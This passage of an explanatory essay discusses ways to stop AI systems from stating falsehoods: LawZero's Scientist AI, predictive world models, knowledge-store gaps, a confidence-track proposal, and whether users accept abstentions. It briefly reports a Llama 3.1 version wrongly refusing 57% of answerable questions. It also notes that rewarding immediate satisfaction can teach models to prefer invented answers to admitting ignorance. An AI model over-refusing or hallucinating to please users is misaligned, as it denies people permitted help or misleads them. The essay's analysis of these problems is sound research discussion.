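Sorting the data into facts and claims will be difficult. LawZero gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a fact, but a training set would normally contain a weather service's report of that average. Treating such reports only as claims would leave very few facts, while treating them as facts would let in errors from faulty thermometers or typing. Bengio and colleagues want the sorting process to classify most sources as claims by default, which is the safer choice, but they specify what it must achieve without providing a complete algorithm.

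The Predictor would then have to generalise from the facts it was given to very different ones. Thermometer readings and theorems may not teach it what it means for a statement about a medieval king to be true. It might instead learn to predict what well-informed people would say, which is usually true, but not when they are all mistaken. Bengio and colleagues argue that separating facts from claims should prevent this. That assumption is probably the most important one to test.

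The system can abstain, but the rule that Bengio and colleagues set out in most detail is for danger and not for ignorance. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also finds a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system returns "noprediction". To decide, it compares the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with and without the answer. If the risk without the answer were 1%, the difference would be

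ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75

and the system abstains if this is above a chosen limit.

When the Predictor is uncertain about a statement, it should return a middling probability. A developer could turn this into a truth constraint by releasing only statements with a probability above, say, 95%. If the Predictor were well calibrated on those statements, at most 5% of them would be false. This is the confidence target described earlier, applied to single statements.

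Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The theorem concerns harm that would require many coordinated mistakes. It doesn't limit ordinary errors, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An invented birthday could easily be a mistake of that kind. Their separate argument for accuracy depends on further assumptions about what the Predictor learns.

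In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced this work as a "new mathematical framework". *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. LawZero's research page includes an experiment on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, but it tests whether they can detect changes to their own internal activity rather than whether their answers are true. These publications argue that a Scientist AI would make fewer false statements, but they don't measure whether it does.

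Researchers could test part of the idea without building the whole system by training two small models on the same text and labeling every claim with its source and date for only one of them. If contextualization works, the model with the labels should assign more accurate probabilities to claims, especially to mistakes that many pages have copied.

### Learned predictive world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation. He has argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent 1% chance of ruling out every correct continuation, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of still being correct. For 500 tokens, the chance is below 1%.

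Language models often write correct answers of that length, which this argument implies should be rare. Most tokens have little risk of error, while a few, such as the first digit of a date, have a high risk. Models can also correct a mistake later in the same answer, which the calculation assumes they can't do.

LeCun would instead train systems on video and other sensory data to predict what happens next. His proposed design predicts an abstract description of the next state, because predicting every pixel would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves. A system could plan with such a model by comparing the predicted results of different actions. SayCan's value function is a very limited model of this kind, since it predicts only whether a skill will succeed.

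This could provide a useful truth constraint for physical claims, as in the earlier example of the stack of crates. Genuine video of a falling crate is also a better training signal than text in one respect, because it shows how the crate fell, while text can repeat a misconception about falling objects.

The system would still need to translate each drafted sentence into a state and an action, and this step could go wrong in the same ways as claim extraction. It would also help little with names and dates.

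Good prediction also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Babylonian astronomers used repeating cycles to predict eclipses without knowing what caused them. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls for "mechanistic" world models, which would discover the relevant variables, which ones are connected, and how they affect each other. It reports progress on each part, mostly in isolation, but says no existing method does everything such a model requires.

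A model that has learned only a pattern may fail when conditions change, like Russell's turkey. For example, a model trained on thousands of full crates might predict wrongly for empty ones, which weigh much less. Predictive world models could plausibly reduce hallucination on physical questions, but a direct test would have to connect one to a language model and count the false statements with and without it.

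## What could a truth-constrained system not say, and who decides what is true?

Cameras can't show most of the facts people ask about, so a truth constraint usually checks claims against a store of statements that people have compiled. The store omits many true statements and contains some false ones. What the system can say depends on who compiles the store and how the system treats claims that aren't in it.

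### Two readings of a missing fact

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses an example entry for Marie Curie to explain two ways of reading a store. The entry lists her Nobel Prize in Physics and Franklin Medal but omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Under the closed-world reading, anything missing from the store is false, while under the open-world reading it is unknown.

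| Question | Correct answer | Closed-world reading | Open-world reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Curie win the Nobel Prize in Physics? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did she win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Was she an Australian citizen? | No | No | Unknown |

The closed-world reading works well for a company's payroll, because someone who isn't on it almost certainly doesn't work there. With an encyclopedia, it treats every true statement that the encyclopedia leaves out as false. The open-world reading avoids this, but a system that follows it can never answer "no", since any missing statement might be true.

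The Licensing Oracle abstains on any missing claim, so with this entry it would block Curie's Chemistry prize just as it would block an invented prize, even though most chatbots can correctly report her real one.

Such a gate also blocks true denials. Stephen Hawking never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, but most stores contain only positive statements, so a lookup finds nothing to support the denial.

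Developers can get around this by recording which parts of a store are complete. If someone has marked the list of physics laureates as complete, the system can safely answer that Hawking didn't win. Recording a count also helps. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, Curie won 37 awards. If the store records that total but lists only two of the awards, the system can calculate that 35 are missing, so it shouldn't answer "no" to a question about another award.

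Where nobody has recorded whether a list is complete, a program can estimate this from signs such as how famous the person is and whether the list has stopped growing. Razniewski and colleagues describe a test of this method on ten relations, such as birthplace. The method scored at least 90% for every relation except spouses, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts of "complete".

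### How much public stores leave out

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined the entries for 6.5 million people in Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge graph. About 64% had no birthplace, 62% had no citizenship and 99% had no ethnicity. A gate that relied on Wikidata would therefore have to abstain on the birthplaces of nearly two thirds of these people and of everyone without an entry.

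These gaps have existed for years. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reported that Freebase had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, 2016) reported that Wikidata named the father of only 2% of the people in it.

The gaps also affect some users more than others. About 53% of the citizenship statements in Kronk's data were for countries in Western Europe and North America, which have 14% of the world's population. (The data may include duplicates, because people with any citizenship averaged two such statements each, which seems high.) Every person had a name in English, but only 18% had one in Hindi and 5% in Swahili. A gate that searched for names as users typed them would fail much more often in Hindi and Swahili than in English.

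It can be hard to tell a gap from an error. If Ann's entry lists Bob as her husband, Bob's entry should list Ann as his wife. If it doesn't, an editor could add the missing link, but Ann's entry might be wrong. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found that enforcing all of Wikidata's rules of this general kind would point to millions of possibly missing triples, and it also warns that the existing triples might be wrong.

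### Claims that don't fit in a store

Some claims would be hard to check even if volunteers filled every gap. Playing the violin was one of Albert Einstein's hobbies, but nobody could list them all, because it is unclear whether going for a walk counts. Other claims are hard to check for different reasons, and a system that blocked them all would be nearly useless for conversation.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the constraint should do |
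|---|---|---|
| Facts that change | "The capital of China is Chang'an" | Qualify with a date, or block if a newer entry contradicts it |
| Ambiguous names | "Abrams Creek is 18.0 km long" | Qualify by adding the state, or ask which creek the user means |
| Predictions | "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" | Attribute to a forecaster, or qualify with a probability |
| Disputed findings | "Hallucination is inevitable" | Attribute each view to the people who hold it |
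| Generalisations | "Hardly anyone is born in the countryside" | Qualify by naming the sample, or block if the sample is misleading |
| Multi-step inferences | "This astronomer discovered the most planets" | Release if every step holds, and otherwise block |
| Advice | "You should take the train" | Check the times and prices behind it, and ignore the recommendation |
| Fiction | "The detective opened the door" | Ignore |

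Chang'an was once the capital of China, so an old record can support the false claim that it still is. Xu, who gives this example, calls it outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, but the user is misinformed either way. A store can keep start and end dates for such facts, though someone still has to notice when a fact stops being true.

A system that generalises may describe its store and present the result as a description of the world. Among the people in Kronk's data whose birthplace a program could classify, only 2.5% were born in rural areas, compared with a worldwide baseline of 27.4%. A system that calculated the worldwide share from Wikidata would be wrong by a factor of eleven, even if every triple it used were true.

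Inferences can fail in the same way. To name the astronomer who discovered the most planets, a system counts the planets listed for each astronomer and picks the highest number. If the real record holder is missing from the store, the system will confidently name someone else. An inference that depends on something being absent from the store is safe only if the relevant list is complete. So under the open-world reading, a request for all Nobel Peace Prize winners who were not US citizens should return nothing, because the store might lack a record of someone's US citizenship.

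When nobody can settle a disputed finding, it is still easy to check who claims it. A single entry on whether hallucination is inevitable would favor one position, but a store could accurately record that OpenAI says it isn't and Xu says it is.

Attribution can also become a loophole. "Some people say the Earth is flat" is true, but a system that accepted it as an answer about the shape of the Earth would mislead its users. Attribution should be for questions on which informed people disagree, and someone has to decide which questions those are.

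Advice and fiction raise a different problem, because the system must recognise them before it can exempt them from the constraint. Ackermann and Emanuilov say the Licensing Oracle isn't meant for creative writing or subjective judgement, but a lookup can't determine whether a sentence is part of a story. If a learned classifier labels an invented court case as fiction, the system won't check it and the user will get a false citation.

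### Who fills the store

Whoever chooses the store also determines whose mistakes the system will repeat. Suppose a volunteer mistypes a river's length on Wikipedia, and the Licensing Oracle's graph picks up the mistake through DBpedia. The gate would then approve the wrong figure. A user who believes the system has verified it might put it on a web page, which another volunteer might later cite as a source. An ordinary chatbot could make the same mistake, but its users would have more reason to doubt the figure.

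An institution may check its facts more carefully than volunteers, but it also has its own interests. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers only from a library of over 4,000 World Bank reports. More than 2,200 people used it over five months, and the researchers, several of whom work for the World Bank, interviewed 20 of them. Users trusted the assistant partly because they trusted the Bank. One policy analyst saw no need to worry about having done too little research, because the reports came from the Bank.

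That is reasonable for many facts about the Bank's work. But the Bank also evaluates projects it paid for, so an answer about whether a project succeeded could have accurate citations and still leave out the critics.

Some of the users also took "I don't know" to mean there was a gap in the research. This closed-world reading is valid only if the library contains all the research on the subject. A more informative abstention would be "I found nothing about this in the World Bank's reports".

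### A store with several confidence tracks

*Improving Truth-Seeking in LLMs*, a 2026 proposal by a doctor and lawyer who develops cancer drugs, describes a store that could represent disagreement. The forum LessWrong, where it was posted, automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models, but that doesn't affect whether the design would work.

The system would check this store before answering any question. Each entry would have a confidence score, its sources and a history of changes. If good evidence conflicted, the store would keep both claims as separate "tracks", lower their scores and label the conflict "equipoise". Basic laws of nature would have "constitutional" status, making them extremely hard to override. Other claims would also become harder to overturn as their confidence scores rose, which the author calls a ratchet.

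In the author's example, researchers expect a drug to work against two types of cancer, but it fails badly in a trial on the first. The system lowers its confidence that the drug works against either cancer. Laboratory results then suggest that the drug only stops cells of the first cancer from growing but kills cells of the second. The system adds this as a rival explanation and keeps both until data from the second cancer favour the new one.

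This records the evidence better than a single triple for "the drug works" or "the drug doesn't work", because a doctor could see the failed trial, the rival explanation and what evidence would decide between them. Under the proposal, scores would also depend on the size and quality of studies and on whether sources are independent. But the proposal has no formula for combining these factors, and the results would depend heavily on which formula is used.

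The ratchet is harder to defend. Suppose the store holds a false claim at 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. A new study then finds results that are 20 times as likely if the claim is false. Under ordinary probability, confidence falls to 49%. If the ratchet made the system treat those results as only 5 times as likely, confidence would fall only to 79%. The high starting confidence already makes the claim hard to overturn, so an extra burden of proof counts that confidence twice and keeps early mistakes in the store longer. If the ratchet is meant only to require strong evidence against confident claims, it adds nothing, because ordinary probability already requires that.

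Constitutional status has a similar problem. The author's first example is the core laws of classical physics, under which moving clocks run at the same rate as stationary ones. Clocks on GPS satellites don't, and engineers must correct for the difference. A store would need to record both each law and where it applies. The drug example also gives constitutional status to principles of pharmacology, which are much less certain than the conservation of energy. The author doesn't say who would decide which principles qualify.

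The same store would supply public resources such as Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, so that readers could find mistakes. This would help only if readers checked entries against independent sources, because a chatbot using the same store would confirm the mistakes.

The author reports no experiment and calls the costs in speed, storage and maintenance "manageable" without giving figures. A small test could take medical claims that later trials overturned, give the system the evidence in the order it appeared, and measure how quickly its answers changed with and without the ratchet.

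### The costs of checking

Checking can take a lot of computation. If the 22 model calls in Hintsanen's composite gate ran one after another and took two seconds each, the user would wait 44 seconds. Running some calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

Reading a store takes much less time and energy. Kronk's program processed the data on all 6.5 million people in about eight minutes on one Windows computer, using an estimated 10 watt-hours, or about half a phone charge. So the delay in a system like the Licensing Oracle probably comes mostly from the models that draft the answer and extract claims from it.

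Maintaining a fact store is likely to take more resources than looking facts up in it. If a volunteer needed two minutes to find and enter each birthplace, adding the 4.15 million missing from Kronk's data would take about 138,000 hours, or nearly 80 people working full time for a year, for one relation in one store. Many of those birthplaces may not be on record anywhere. Software can extract facts from text much faster, but Razniewski and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best programs found only 75% of the facts in a popular test.

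### Would users accept the abstentions?

The drawback users notice most is that the system answers fewer questions. In 2025, Wei Xing argued in The Conversation that users would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer.

The best evidence on this comes from Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers written in advance by language models. The answers included correct and false ones, and some participants also saw two or four refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, people were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

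When a system refused two questions, a short explanation, such as that it had found conflicting information, raised users' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Refusing also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate to users.

These results support Xing's objection, but they don't show that people would leave. Average satisfaction over all 18 questions was 3.38 for a system that never refused and 3.21 for one that refused twice with explanations. The participants had not chosen the questions, and a false answer had no consequences for them. Someone who has paid a fine because of an invented deadline might rate a refusal more highly.

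The ratings could still cause harm if developers use them in training, because rewarding a model for immediate satisfaction will teach it to prefer a hallucination to an abstention. Developers could also make a model abstain too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable ones.

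A chatbot that always answers may also lead its users to stop admitting their own ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people questions on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost never said "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it.

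Professionals seem more willing to accept abstention. Most of the people Karnatak and colleagues interviewed preferred "I don't know" to a speculative answer, although one said that if the assistant gave that response too often, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Others wanted the assistant to help them rephrase the question or direct them to another source.

A partial answer may also be easier to accept than a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals got the worst reactions and partial answers the mildest. It studied requests refused for safety reasons, but the same approach could work for missing facts. For example, a system that can't confirm a river's length could still say where the river ends.

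OpenAI has already taken some of the risk that Xing describes. It designed a small GPT-5 model to admit uncertainty more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. The model's users may see relatively few abstentions, because everyday questions are usually easier than those in tests such as SimpleQA.

The threshold for answering can also vary with the stakes. With the confidence targets described earlier, a system could require 99% confidence for a drug dose and 60% for a question about a film. Most people would then rarely see it abstain in casual use. But the system would have to identify the stakes, which may not be clear from the question. Someone who asks how deep a river is could be settling a bet or planning to wade across it. When in doubt, asking the user or applying the stricter threshold would be safer than guessing.
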